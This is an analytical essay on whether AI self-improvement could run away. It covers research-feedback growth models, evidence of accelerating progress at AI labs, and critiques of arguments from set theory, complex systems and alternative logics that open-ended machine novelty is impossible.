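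Estimates for software are lower and less certain. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho got about 0.8 in 2024 for the chess program Stockfish, which has unusually good records because its developers test every change in thousands of games. For AI software in general, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 in 2025, with a middle value of 1.2. Using this range, and assuming that returns fall as software approaches a physical limit, they gave a probability of about 60% that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten.

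For people living through a decade of such growth, the speed of the early doublings would matter more than whether r was above 1. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, then r = 1.2 and p = 1.1, and with the values of c and I₀ used in the table, capability becomes infinite after ten years. If β is 0.7 instead, r falls below 1 and p is 0.9, so capability stays finite, but it still grows 1,024-fold in the same ten years.

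### Does computing power set the pace?

In this calculation more AI researchers always speed up research, even if they have no more computers for their experiments. Whether they really would is the main point of dispute between people who expect a software explosion and people who don't. The usual way to state it is with a formula that combines research labour L and computing power for experiments K into research output R:

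$$R = \left(\tfrac12 L^{\rho} + \tfrac12 K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}.$$

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well one input can replace the other. Suppose L = K = 1 at first, and AI then multiplies labour by 100 while computing power stays the same. If σ = 2, research output rises 30-fold. If σ = 1 (the limit as ρ approaches 0), it rises tenfold. If σ = 0.5, it doesn't quite double, and no amount of additional AI labour would make it double. In that last case, better AI stops speeding up research until someone builds more computers or finds ways to run experiments with less computing power.

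Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ in 2025 using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they counted all computing power equally, σ was about 2.6, which would mean labour could easily replace computing. When they counted how many experiments a company could run at the size of the best current models, σ was close to zero. As models grow, a given amount of computing allows fewer full-size experiments. Which measure is right depends on how much researchers can learn from small ones.

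Evidence is mixed on whether small experiments can show how valuable an advance will be. Earlier research found that training efficiency rose roughly 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues reported that improvements that work at small scale explain less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, whose advantage increases with the size of the model. If future advances are like this, small experiments will understate their value. But the transformer's inventors needed only eight processors and a few days to show that it beat its rivals at translation, so a small experiment was enough to reveal that the idea was promising.

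In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power that Astra experiments used for one kind of training fell by 59% in a week. Experiments on other models used about 85% of the freed computing power. This suggests that a shortage of computing power normally kept researchers from running all the experiments they had in mind, but it doesn't show how much progress the extra experiments produced. In a survey for the November report, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best coding agents. The choice was hypothetical, but it suggests that good agents can make up for a substantial loss of either.

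### What an observed speed-up can settle

The best public measurement of feedback at a single company is METR's estimate that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), based on eleven weeks of work with access to internal data, compares the growth in Anthropic's scores on a combined benchmark index since October 2025 with the growth between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the recent rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

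Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. That lower estimate might mean that Anthropic was partly catching up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd had suggested catching up as a possible explanation for an earlier jump in Anthropic's scores, along with a fluke and an unusually large increase in the computing power used for training, which a company can't repeat indefinitely. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power does not explain the later acceleration.

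METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is harder for outsiders to assess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The redacted material includes the analysis of bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Surveys of employees are a poor substitute. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that Anthropic's survey mostly captured impressions and didn't correspond to any clear definition of a speed-up. Even an accurate figure for how much faster people work would not show how much faster the models improve, because the models' improvement also depends on computing power.

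Suppose that METR's figure is right. It still doesn't reveal p, partly because p depends on how one measures capability. In the growth equation, I grows at an increasing rate whenever p is above zero, so acceleration in I is compatible with weak feedback. The logarithm of I behaves differently:

$$\frac{d(\ln I)}{dt} = c\,I^{\,p-1}.$$

This rate increases only if p is above 1. A benchmark index could measure either I or ln I. The logarithm seems the better reading, since such scores rose by roughly equal amounts each year while the computing power behind the models multiplied. On that reading, a doubled rate of progress is consistent with p being above 1.

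But a single increase in c from AI help would look the same. When a company first gives its researchers good coding agents, they speed up, and if the next generation of agents adds little more, the rate settles at the new level. Spending on staff and computers has also been growing, which the equation ignores. A single year is also too short to tell the cases apart, because the curves for p = 0.5 and p = 1.5 in the table differ by less than a factor of two after one year, and METR's confidence interval is about as wide. A company could learn more by keeping one research team's staff and computing power fixed for several years and recording whether each new generation of agents speeds the team up by more than the last.

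## Whether set theory can describe open-ended novelty

A growth equation can predict how fast a system improves, but not what its next improvement will be. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman and the computer scientist Andrea Roli argue that no mathematics built on sets can make the second kind of prediction for living things. Theirs is the most direct argument that open-ended novelty needs new mathematics, because they name the axioms they claim fail.

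### The uses of a screwdriver

Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The World Is Not a Theorem*, start from "affordances", the psychologist James Gibson's term for the things an object allows an animal to do. In evolution, an old part often gains a new use. The swim bladder, which fish use to control their depth, probably evolved from lungfish lungs after water got into them. Feathers kept animals warm before any animal used them to fly.

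Kauffman and Roli's main example is a screwdriver. It can drive a screw, open a can of paint, wedge a door shut or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. In 1265 nobody could have used one to short an electrical connection, and nobody knows what uses people will find in the next thousand years. Kauffman and Roli conclude that the number of uses is "indefinite", meaning that it is neither a particular number nor infinite. The uses also have no natural order, and nobody can deduce one from another. Someone who knows only that an engine block is serving as a paperweight can't infer that its corners can crack a coconut.

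Kauffman and Roli then argue that the axioms of set theory fail for the uses of objects. Nobody can list all the uses of a screwdriver or of an engine block, so nobody can prove that the two sets of uses are the same, and they conclude that the axiom of extensionality fails. The axiom of choice is equivalent to the statement that every set can be well-ordered. They say that uses have no order, so this axiom fails as well. They also argue that numbers can't be defined. One old definition makes zero the set of all sets with no members, which they translate as the set of all objects with no uses, and they deny that this makes sense. They conclude that without numbers there are no equations, and therefore no calculus.

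Kauffman and Roli applied this to artificial intelligence in a single sentence of *A third transition in science?* (2023). They write that organisms acting in the world cannot be universal Turing machines, and that this rules out general artificial intelligence. They call their case against set theory a conceptual demonstration and don't expect a formal proof, because proving that set theory doesn't apply would seem to require set theory.

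That is a weak reason for not expecting a proof. Mathematicians regularly use set theory to prove limits on sets. In ZFC, for example, the argument behind Russell's paradox proves that no set contains every set. The real obstacle is that nobody has defined "use" precisely enough to prove anything about it.

### What the two axioms require

Extensionality makes two sets equal when they have the same members, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can find out whether they do. In the earlier example, one program prints only zeros, and another does the same but adds a 1 if some program P ever halts. The two print the same set of digits exactly when P never halts, so no algorithm can decide for every P whether their outputs are equal. Proof can fail too. If P searches for a contradiction in ZFC and halts when it finds one, the outputs are equal exactly when ZFC is consistent, which ZFC can't prove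 if it is true. Yet both outputs are ordinary sets of whole numbers, and extensionality still holds for them.

A set doesn't need a complete list of its members either. Kauffman and Roli point out that the universe will never make every possible protein 200 amino acids long. There are 20²⁰⁰ of them, or about 10²⁶⁰. Even if each of the 10⁸⁰ particles in the universe made a new one every 10⁻⁴³ seconds, making them all would take about 10¹²⁰ times the age of the universe. (Kauffman and Roli say 10³⁷ times, but the figures they start from give 10¹²⁰.) This is a good reason to think that most complex things will never exist. But the possible proteins still form a definite set, with exactly 20²⁰⁰ members.

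Kauffman and Roli answer that mathematicians can't list the real numbers but do know the digits that make up each one, whereas a future use has no name yet and nobody knows what symbols will describe it. So far, however, people have described new uses with existing symbols. The phrase "short an electrical connection" would have meant nothing in 1265, but scribes already used all its letters. The set of all strings of up to a million letters is finite, and it contains every description of a use that anyone will ever write in those letters within that length, along with far more nonsense. Kauffman and Roli mention Jorge Luis Borges's story of a library like this, and note that only a reader's experience separates a meaningful book from a random one. They are right, and this makes the library useless for prediction, but its books still form a set.

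A better objection is that "the uses of a screwdriver" is too vague to pick out a particular set until someone decides, for example, whether opening a red can of paint is a different use from opening a blue one. "The species of beetle" and "the words of English" are vague in the same way, and biologists and lexicographers deal with this by adopting a rule and counting by it, though a different rule would give a different set.

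The argument about choice has a similar flaw. The axiom of choice implies that every set has a well-order, an arrangement in which every non-empty part has a first member. The usual order of the real numbers isn't a well-order, because the positive numbers have no smallest member. ZFC proves that the real numbers have some well-order, but Feferman showed in the 1960s that ZFC can't prove that any particular formula defines one. Orders that nobody can describe are therefore normal under the axiom of choice and aren't evidence against it. Ordering the uses of a screwdriver doesn't require the axiom, since anyone can sort written descriptions of them by length and then alphabetically.

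Calculus also wouldn't collapse without the axiom of choice, contrary to Kauffman and Roli's claim, because the definition of a limit doesn't use it. And numbers don't depend on the uses of an object having an order, since things with no inherent order, such as sheep, can still be counted.

Kauffman and Roli use equations for novelty themselves. In their 2024 paper on the origin of life, Kauffman and Roli model how the number of kinds of molecule, M, grows when existing kinds combine into new ones. Each group of i kinds produces a new kind with probability αⁱ, which gives

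$$M_{t+1} = M_t + \sum_{i=1}^{M_t}\alpha^i\binom{M_t}{i} = M_t + (1+\alpha)^{M_t} - 1.$$

With α = 0.1 and 10 initial kinds, the formula gives about 12, 14, 16, 20, 26, 36, 67 and 666 kinds after successive steps, and more than 10²⁷ after the ninth. They also report that Kauffman and others have applied this theory to technology. Yet their 2021 paper lists technological evolution among the things that set theory cannot describe. The formula predicts how many new kinds appear but not which ones. A narrower claim would therefore at least be consistent with their own work, namely that mathematics can't be used to deduce the content of a novelty in advance.

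### An urn that gains new colours

The standard axioms of probability start from the sample space, the set of all possible outcomes. Kauffman and Roli considered whether an approximate theory of evolution might be possible, but objected that nobody knows evolution's sample space. Without it, nobody can assign probabilities or estimate a prediction's likely error, as forecasters can for chaotic systems.

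Kauffman's own work inspired a model that avoids part of this difficulty. He calls everything one step away from what already exists the "adjacent possible", and he argues that each novelty enlarges it. In *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2013) represent the possibilities as coloured balls in an urn. At each step, they draw a ball at random and put it back with ρ extra balls of the same colour. If that colour has never been drawn before, they also add ν + 1 balls of colours not yet in the urn.

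Suppose ρ = 2 and ν = 1, and the urn starts with one red ball and one blue. The first draw is always a novelty. Say it is red. The urn then holds three red balls, the blue one, and two balls of new colours, green and yellow. Three of the six balls have colours that nobody has drawn, so the second draw is a novelty with probability 1/2. If it is, four of the ten balls then have undrawn colours, and if it isn't, three of eight do. The probability that the third draw is a novelty is therefore

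$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{4}{10} + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{3}{8} = 0.3875.$$

In the long run, the number of colours drawn, D, depends on the number of draws, t, and on N₀, the number of balls at the start:

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = \frac{N_0 + \nu D}{N_0 + (\nu+1)D + \rho t}.$$

The numerator counts the balls with undrawn colours and the denominator counts all the balls. If ν is smaller than ρ, D grows like t^(ν/ρ), which is the square root of t in the example, so novelties get rarer but never stop. If ν is larger than ρ, novelties keep arriving at a steady rate, which is about one draw in three when ν = 2 and ρ = 1.

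Tria and colleagues compared the model with records of new words in books, new songs in listening histories, first edits of Wikipedia pages and new tags on a bookmarking site. In all of them, the number of novelties grew roughly as a power of t, with exponents from 0.45 for the books to 0.78 for the tags. Fred Hoppe's older urn also produces new colours without end, but one novelty doesn't lead to others. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) explains that the number of novelties in Hoppe's urn grows only logarithmically, which doesn't fit such data, so observation can decide between these two mathematical theories of novelty.

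All of this follows the ordinary rules of probability. If we number the colours in the order in which they enter the urn, every possible history is a sequence of whole numbers, and we can define the set of all such sequences before the first draw. *Damping effect in innovation processes* (2021) also treats the model as an urn with infinitely many colours.

Statisticians can even estimate the chance of a novelty without knowing what is in the urn. In 1953, I. J. Good published a method, which he credited to Turing, that can estimate the probability that the next butterfly in a survey belongs to a new species. The estimate is the number of species caught exactly once divided by the number of butterflies caught. If 12 species have been caught exactly once among 200 butterflies, the estimate is 6%. The method assumes that the next butterfly comes from the same population as the others, and Kauffman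 and Roli could fairly object that evolution doesn't guarantee this. There is also no guarantee that ν and ρ stay constant.

The urn model also doesn't specify what the novelties are. "Colour 17" might stand for a swim bladder or a pop song. Tria and colleagues say they treat the processes that create novelties, such as recombining old parts or finding new functions for them, as a black box. Kauffman and Roli are right on this point, and no existing model would have predicted the swim bladder.

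It is less clear whether this is a fact about people or about the world. In the published peer review of *The World Is Not a Theorem*, one reviewer asked this and suggested that the positions of all the molecules in an organism might in principle supply a space of possibilities, though an unmanageable one. Kauffman and Roli replied that the limit is ontological, a fact about the world, because possibilities are ontological. But when they answer a similar objection in the paper, they say they mean that it is impossible for humans. Their examples, which concern what people can list and deduce, support only this weaker claim. Another reviewer proposed category theory, which describes things through the maps between them, as a richer language. Kauffman and Roli added some references to such approaches but did not pursue them.

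### Can a program tell what matters?

Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Kauffman made the case against general AI more fully in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022). They imagine a robot that has to open coconuts and has only an engine block, which it uses as a paperweight. The robot might bump into the block and learn that the block is hard and has sharp corners. But nothing in its program connects sharp corners with opening coconuts, and it has no partial successes to indicate that it is getting closer to a solution. They argue that an organism can find such a use, whereas an algorithm is limited to the categories it started with.

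*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) generalizes this. Organisms live in a "large world", where clues are scarce and ambiguous and nobody has defined the problem, whereas algorithms operate in a "small world" whose terms a programmer has fixed. Before an organism can solve a problem, it has to work out which features of its surroundings matter, and the answer depends on the organism. A paramecium, for example, has to drill through water as if it were syrup, while a porpoise hardly notices that water is viscous.

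They argue that no algorithm can fully do this, mainly because it leads to a regress. An algorithm needs a set of candidates in which to search for the relevant features. Choosing that set is another search problem, which needs its own set of candidates, and so on.

But the same regress would paralyse organisms unless something stopped it. Jaeger and colleagues explain that bacteria avoid it because they swim towards sugar automatically, a response that evolved through trial and error over many generations. The response sometimes fails, but it works well enough. Computers can use trial and error too. An image-recognition network trained on pictures of cats can learn to respond to fur and whiskers without anyone telling it to look for them.

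An experiment from 2002 comes close to the robot's problem. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell had an evolutionary program design electronic circuits on a real circuit board, and scored each circuit on how well it produced an oscillating signal. One successful circuit used the board's tracks as an aerial and picked up a signal from a nearby computer instead of generating its own. The program could find this use, which nobody had listed for a circuit board, because it tested physical circuits and because the scoring rewarded partial success, which the coconut robot never gets.

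Jaeger and colleagues would answer that people chose the score. In their view, a machine's goals always come from outside, and something that can't die has no reason to care about anything. This may well matter to whether machines have goals of their own, but it matters less to what they can invent, since an engineer can be inventive about a problem that an employer chose. They also accept that a program can mimic the ability to find what is relevant, and deny only that it can capture this ability completely. A machine doesn't need to capture it completely to design better machines.

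They also draw on the biologist Robert Rosen, who held that no algorithm can completely model a system, such as a cell, whose components all produce one another. In 2009, Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart wrote a computable version of this mutual production, though some of Rosen's defenders deny that it captures what he meant.

### Minds as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reach a similar conclusion from the mathematics of complex systems in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs their argument roughly as follows:

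1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. No mathematical model can predict the behaviour of a complex system accurately enough for engineering.
3. Engineers can build a machine with human-level intelligence only by emulating the brain, which requires such a model.
4. So human-level AI is impossible, and so is a singularity.

Landgrebe and Smith expect mathematicians to discover new kinds of model. But they think that modelling a mind would take a greater advance than the invention of calculus, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out such an advance. They therefore don't think anyone will ever develop the mathematics that a singularity would need.

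Rapaport answers that "cannot" may mean either that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems or that no possible method could. Turing's proof about the halting problem establishes the second kind of impossibility. Landgrebe and Smith claim the second kind too, but all their evidence is for the first. The opinion of two great physicists isn't a proof, and our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus. Rapaport also notes that a complex-systems textbook Landgrebe and Smith cite describes such systems as algorithmic and rejects the idea that nobody can understand them.

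The third premise is weaker still. A self-driving car can be useful without a mathematical proof of safety if it has fewer serious accidents than human drivers. People also act on incomplete models of the world, and Rapaport suggests that they have to, because anyone who tried to take everything into account would never act. Landgrebe and Smith thought it impossible even to begin collecting the data that a neural network would need to respond appropriately in any conversation. Language models now converse, with mistakes, on almost any subject, although nobody has a complete theory of conversation. Rapaport doubts that they understand what they write, but even if he is right, they can write it without an emulated brain.

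### Predicting a novelty and producing one

Kauffman and Roli say that a computer model of evolution would need a list of affordances. John Conway's Game of Life, published in 1970, shows that a program can produce things that nobody has listed. The game runs on a grid of cells. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. The glider, a pattern of five live cells that moves diagonally across the grid, isn't in the rules. People discovered it by running the game. Later they used streams of gliders as signals to build a working computer inside the game.

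The program produced the glider, but people had to notice what it could be used for. A self-improving machine would have to produce new things and also find uses for them. It could find the uses by trying each candidate and measuring whether it helps, as natural selection in effect does. It wouldn't have to describe the successful candidate in full beforehand, because a full description would already be the invention.

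Some prediction is still necessary, because a blind search through 10²⁶⁰ proteins would never succeed. But predictions about where to search only have to be better than chance. In 2003 Brian Kuhlman, David Baker and their colleagues used a computer to design a protein of 93 amino acids with a shape unknown in nature. They used approximate formulas for the forces between atoms and searched only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. When they made the protein in the laboratory, it folded almost exactly as planned.

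If Kauffman and Roli are right that nobody can deduce new uses, machines will have to discover many of them by experiment, and experiments take time and equipment. A machine looking for faster algorithms can test thousands of ideas in a day, but however well it reasons, one looking for new materials or medicines may wait months for a single result.

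## Logics proposed in place of classical logic

Some critics think the problem lies in classical logic itself, which underlies set theory. Gotthard Günther wanted a logic with more than two truth values, and Hegelich and colleagues take the idea of several logical domains from him. Other logicians have changed the rules about contradictions, proofs of existence, or which sets exist.

Two questions help to judge whether replacing classical logic could matter for self-improvement. The first is whether an ordinary program can carry out the new logic's proofs. If it can, existing computers can already use the logic, so adopting it adds no computing power, though it may make some problems easier to state. The second is whether the diagonal argument, which Gödel and Turing used to prove their theorems, still works in the new logic.

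### Günther's case against two values

In the 1960s Günther worked at the University of Illinois's Biological Computer Laboratory, a centre of cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems. In *Cybernetic Ontology and Transjunctional Operations*, first published in 1962, Günther (2004) argues that classical logic can describe either objects or the concepts of the subject describing them, but not both at once. He concludes that no two-valued theory can describe a world that contains both subjects and objects.

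Günther (1965), in *Cybernetics and the Transition from Classical to Trans-Classical Logic*, applied this to a computer that maps its surroundings. Two values are enough to relate the map to the thing mapped, but a system that refers to itself also needs an observer, separate from both, who can compare them. Günther wanted two values to designate the map and the thing, and a further value, which designates nothing, for the observer. By his count, the smallest logic that provides all this has four values. He considered extra values necessary but not sufficient for a theory of self-reference.

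The argument treats kinds of thing as truth values. A chess program distinguishes six kinds of piece without using six truth values, and a program can label three records "map", "thing" and "observer" in the same way. A program can also use its own source code, by Kleene's recursion theorem. On the view in *Contexturality* (Ditterich 1991), a sympathetic account of Günther's work, this would be too narrow, because a sentence or formula that refers to itself is not yet a system that distinguishes itself from its environment. But a robot vacuum cleaner that marks its own position on its map already makes that distinction to a small degree, using binary arithmetic.

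### Several two-valued logics at once

Günther combined several two-valued systems rather than adding a value halfway between true and false. Ditterich explains that the values 1, 2 and 3 form three linked subsystems, which use the pairs 1–2, 2–3 and 1–3. The first stands for thinking about an object, the second for thinking about that thinking, and the third joins them into a unit. Günther later called such a subsystem a "contexture" and the logic "polycontextural".

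He also introduced connectives called transjunctions. A connective such as "and" takes two inputs, so within one subsystem it has four cases to cover. The results could include up to four different values, but classical connectives use at most two. There are 15 possible patterns of which cases share the same result, and classical logic uses eight. Transjunctions use some of the others. Given the inputs 1 and 2, a transjunction might return 3, which rejects the choice between 1 and 2, as a judge may rule that a court has no jurisdiction instead of deciding for either party.

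Leitgeb (1997), in *A Class of n-Valued Statement Calculi*, reconstructed part of this logic with exact definitions. In one of his examples, two programs share the same data but read the values differently:

| Value | Program 1 reads it as | Program 2 reads it as |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | irrelevant |
| 2 | false | true |
| 3 | irrelevant | false |

The programs take turns. Program 1 gives statement Q the opposite truth value to statement P, and program 2 gives Q the same truth value as P. If both used ordinary truth values and P were true, Q would flip between false and true forever. If P instead has the value 1, program 1 reads it as true and sets Q to 2, its value for false. The value 1 is neither true nor false for program 2, so program 2 does nothing. Q stays at 2, which is false for program 1 and true for program 2, and each program still follows classical logic within its own pair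 of values.

The conflict ends only because program 2 can't read P. If P starts at 2, both programs can read it, and Q alternates between 1 and 2.

Leitgeb wrote the example in the style of an ordinary programming language, so this logic can run on existing computers. He also gave a set of axioms for the part of the logic without "for every" and "there is", which is complete under certain conditions. Classical logic can describe the whole system from outside, because the statement "Q has the value 2" is itself either true or false.

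Hardware with three-way switches wouldn't change this, since a binary computer can represent three values with two bits. Weatherby (2017) recounts in *Hegel 2.0* that even the Soviet SETUN of 1958, the first computer designed around three-valued digits, used two gates per digit and left part of their capacity unused. An American successor of the early 1970s was a program that ran on a binary machine.

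### The diagonal argument with more than two values

In 1969 the mathematician F. William Lawvere found a common core in the arguments of Cantor, Russell, Gödel and Turing. Take a collection of descriptions, each of which assigns a value to every description in the collection, including itself. Write e(a, b) for the value that description a assigns to b. Suppose the collection is complete, in the sense that every possible way of assigning values has a description. Then:

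1. Pick any operation f that turns values into values, and assign to each b the value f(e(b, b)).
2. Since the collection is complete, some description k makes this assignment, so e(k, b) = f(e(b, b)) for every b.
3. Setting b = k gives

$$e(k,k) = f\big(e(k,k)\big).$$

So f leaves at least one value unchanged. Therefore, if some operation changes every value, the collection can't be complete. With two truth values, negation is such an operation.

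The argument still works with a third value, even if negation leaves that value unchanged, as long as some operation changes every value. Günther's logic has one negation that swaps 1 and 2 and another that swaps 2 and 3. Applied in that order, they change every value, turning 1 into 3, 2 into 1 and 3 into 2. A language with these connectives therefore can't describe every way of assigning its three values to its own descriptions. Chaining negations also works with more values.

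Turing's argument also applies to a halting tester that can answer "neither". Such a tester gives a wrong or unhelpful answer about a program that runs the tester on itself, loops forever if the output is "halts", and stops otherwise.

### Seven laws for an open-ended mind

Hegelich and colleagues set out seven "laws" for an AI whose development never ends:

1. It reasons about the world on one level and about that reasoning on another, in a shared language that lets the upper level rewrite the lower one.
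2. It always has questions it can't decide.
3. It uses the different ways of answering them, its "semantic surplus", as raw material.
4. It builds a successor framework when the present one can't settle a question.
5. It keeps incompatible frameworks side by side, as in Günther's logic.
6. It remembers earlier frameworks along with the context that gave their contents meaning.
7. It has a purpose, which it can revise.

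Hegelich and colleagues call these laws "design interpretations" in one place and necessary in another. Only the second law is supported by a theorem, Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and only for consistent systems that include enough arithmetic. The other laws are choices about how to build a machine.

Hegelich and colleagues base their case for revisable purposes on the idea that a purpose determines which signals count as data. If more data never hurt, and performance at the purpose has an upper limit, then performance must level off as data accumulate, however much computing power the system has. They also claim that every growing stream of data eventually brings performance close to the best possible level. This doesn't follow from the assumptions, because a chess learner that sees only endgames will level off far below the best possible play.

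The argument also depends largely on the assumption of an upper limit. A machine that searches for ever larger primes has a fixed purpose but no highest possible score. Where there is a limit, it may lie far beyond human ability, and a system can keep halving its error rate forever without reaching zero.

Hegelich and colleagues want the system's language to grow, because they don't think changing purposes is enough either. If new purposes only combine a fixed list of basic distinctions using "and", "or" and "not", there are finitely many of them. Three distinctions, for example, allow at most 256 combinations. But a fixed language with arithmetic and "for every" doesn't have this limit, since it can define the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3, and so on without end.

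### Successors that settle open questions

The most original part of the paper is about what a system can learn from a failed proof. A system may try to settle a question x and manage only to reduce it to other questions. Settling all of those would settle x, so if x is undecidable in the system, at least one of the others, b, must be undecidable too. The system can then build two consistent successors, one with b as a new axiom and one with its negation.

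The history of geometry illustrates this (the example is not theirs). For centuries people tried to prove from Euclid's other axioms that a line has exactly one parallel through any point not on it. Their attempts showed that this question was tied to others, such as whether the angles of every triangle add up to 180 degrees. Adding the statement about parallels to the other axioms gives Euclid's geometry, and adding its negation gives the curved geometry that János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky developed in the 1820s.

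Hegelich and colleagues prove the result about b and also prove that the method is fallible. No program, including this system, can reliably tell whether b is undecidable or just hard to decide. If b has a proof that the system hasn't found, adding b only provides a shortcut, and adding its negation produces a contradiction.

Yet the paper's general model assumes that the system always picks a successor that settles something its predecessor couldn't. The system can do this with a Gödel sentence, but it has no general method for questions of wider interest. A successor can also settle a question wrongly. If b is a statement about whole numbers, one of the two successors has a false axiom. For example, Peano arithmetic with the added axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" counts as a successor under the paper's definition. The hard part is choosing between the two, and the paper leaves this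 to a "selection operator" without explaining how it would recognise the truth.

Every successor has undecidable questions of its own, so the diagonal argument applies again at each stage. Hegelich and colleagues welcome this because it keeps the process going. They note that the sequence can continue forever, but nothing guarantees that it will or that a reader would call the changes progress.

### The theorem about fixed architectures

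Their main theorem concerns a system with a fixed description, fixed computable rules and a fixed starting state, which receives nothing from outside. It assumes "persistent algorithmic novelty", meaning roughly that each successor framework contains at least c bits of information that can't be computed from its predecessors. After n successors the history Hₙ must then contain at least cn bits. But the information limit for closed systems allows only logarithmic growth, so

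$$K(H_0) + cn \;\le\; K(H_n) \;\le\; K(\text{rules and starting state}) + 2\log_2 n + \text{constant}.$$

If each successor adds one bit and the original description has a million bits, the two sides conflict after little more than a million successors. No fixed, closed architecture can meet the condition forever.

The proof is sound, but the condition is a poor test of improvement. When a reasoner extends Peano arithmetic with one consistency statement after another, each new system settles a question that the last one couldn't, yet a short program produces the entire sequence, so the sequence fails the condition. A machine could instead find an undecidable sentence at each step and toss a coin to decide whether to add the sentence or its negation. About half its choices would be arbitrary errors, but its history would almost certainly gain about one bit per step. That satisfies a weaker,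 average version of the condition, which the paper shows is enough for the theorem.

Hegelich and colleagues say their theorem doesn't prevent a fixed computer from representing infinitely many states, or a short program from producing endless complexity. Schmidhuber has described a short program that runs all possible programs in turn and so eventually produces every computable history. Hegelich and colleagues reply that such a program doesn't select any one of those histories, which would take information the program lacks.

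Four changes have been proposed to avoid the limit: changing the system's language, its rules, its description of itself, or the information it gets from outside. Only the last would let a machine acting alone avoid it, because a machine that makes the other changes by fixed rules is still running one fixed program.

Hegelich and colleagues rely on outside information, which they expect agents to get from one another. They concede that a finite group of fixed agents is itself a fixed system. To let the group avoid repeating itself, they add an external memory with no size limit, and they want agents with different purposes, who notice different things. The memory alone wouldn't help, since a Turing machine with an endless blank tape has the same information limit. The outside information comes from the agents observing the world, which a single AI with a camera or an internet connection can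 also do.

These proofs use Gödel's theorem and Kolmogorov complexity in their standard forms, and none of them uses Günther's logic. The paper allows statements to have more than two values, but none of its results depend on this. An ordinary program can also keep incompatible frameworks apart by storing them in separate files, much as mathematicians keep the two geometries separate.

### Reasoning with contradictions

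Hegelich and colleagues worry that a classical system collapses when it meets a contradiction, because a contradiction implies every statement. Paraconsistent logics drop that rule. In 1979 the philosopher Graham Priest proposed one called LP, the "logic of paradox", in which a statement may be true (T), false (F) or both (B):

| A | not A | A and C, for C = T, B, F | A or C, for C = T, B, F |
|---|---|---|---|
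| T | F | T, B, F | T, T, T |
| B | B | B, B, F | T, B, B |
| F | T | F, F, F | T, B, F |

An inference is valid if the conclusion is T or B whenever all the premises are. Let "it is raining" be B and "the moon is larger than the sun" be F. Then "it is not raining" is also B, but the statement about the moon is F, so it doesn't follow from the contradiction.

A very common way of reasoning is invalid in LP. In classical logic, C follows from "A or C" and "not A". In LP this fails when A has the value B and C has the value F, because both premises are then B and the conclusion is F. A detective reasoning in LP who has narrowed the suspects to two and cleared one can't conclude that the other did it, unless the evidence about the first is free of contradiction.

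The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has proposed a related logic with four values (true, false, both and neither) as a basis for AI. A system that averages these values over many situations gets separate measures of the evidence for and against a statement. It therefore records a case where seven witnesses saw rain and three saw none differently from a case with no witnesses. Goertzel intends the logic for ordinary computers. It is a sensible way to store conflicting reports, but a classical program can do the same by keeping two counts.

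LP escapes one form of the diagonal argument. "This sentence is false" can have the value B, and every operation built from "not", "and" and "or" leaves B unchanged when B is its only input. One can therefore discuss the truth of an LP language's sentences within that language without having to accept every sentence. But LP can't express that a sentence is only true, meaning true and not also false. If one adds an expression for this, the operation "it is not the case that A is only true" turns T into F and both B and F into T. This operation leaves no value unchanged, so Lawvere's argument applies again.

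### An arithmetic that decides everything

Gödel's first theorem assumes consistency, and some inconsistent arithmetics avoid its conclusion. A small one treats the numbers from 0 to 9 as usual and merges all larger numbers into one. That number is both equal and unequal to itself, because it stands for many different numbers. So "10 = 11" is B, "2 + 3 = 5" is T and "2 + 3 = 6" is F. Under the rules of LP, every truth about the whole numbers holds in this arithmetic. Because it has only eleven objects, a program can determine the value of any sentence by checking finitely many cases. The arithmetic is complete and decidable, and some sentences don't hold in it. Gödel's theorem rules out this combination for consistent systems.

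This achievement is of limited use because many falsehoods are also acceptable in this arithmetic. "7 + 8 = 16" is B, since 15 and 16 have merged. Goldbach's conjecture is acceptable, because 4, 6 and 8 are sums of two primes and so is the merged number (5 + 5). But its negation is also acceptable, because 5 + 5 is also unequal to the merged number. Starting the merger at an enormous number instead of 10 makes small sums reliable, but questions about all numbers still have the same problem. A program that used this arithmetic to decide whether other programs ever halt would often accept both answers.

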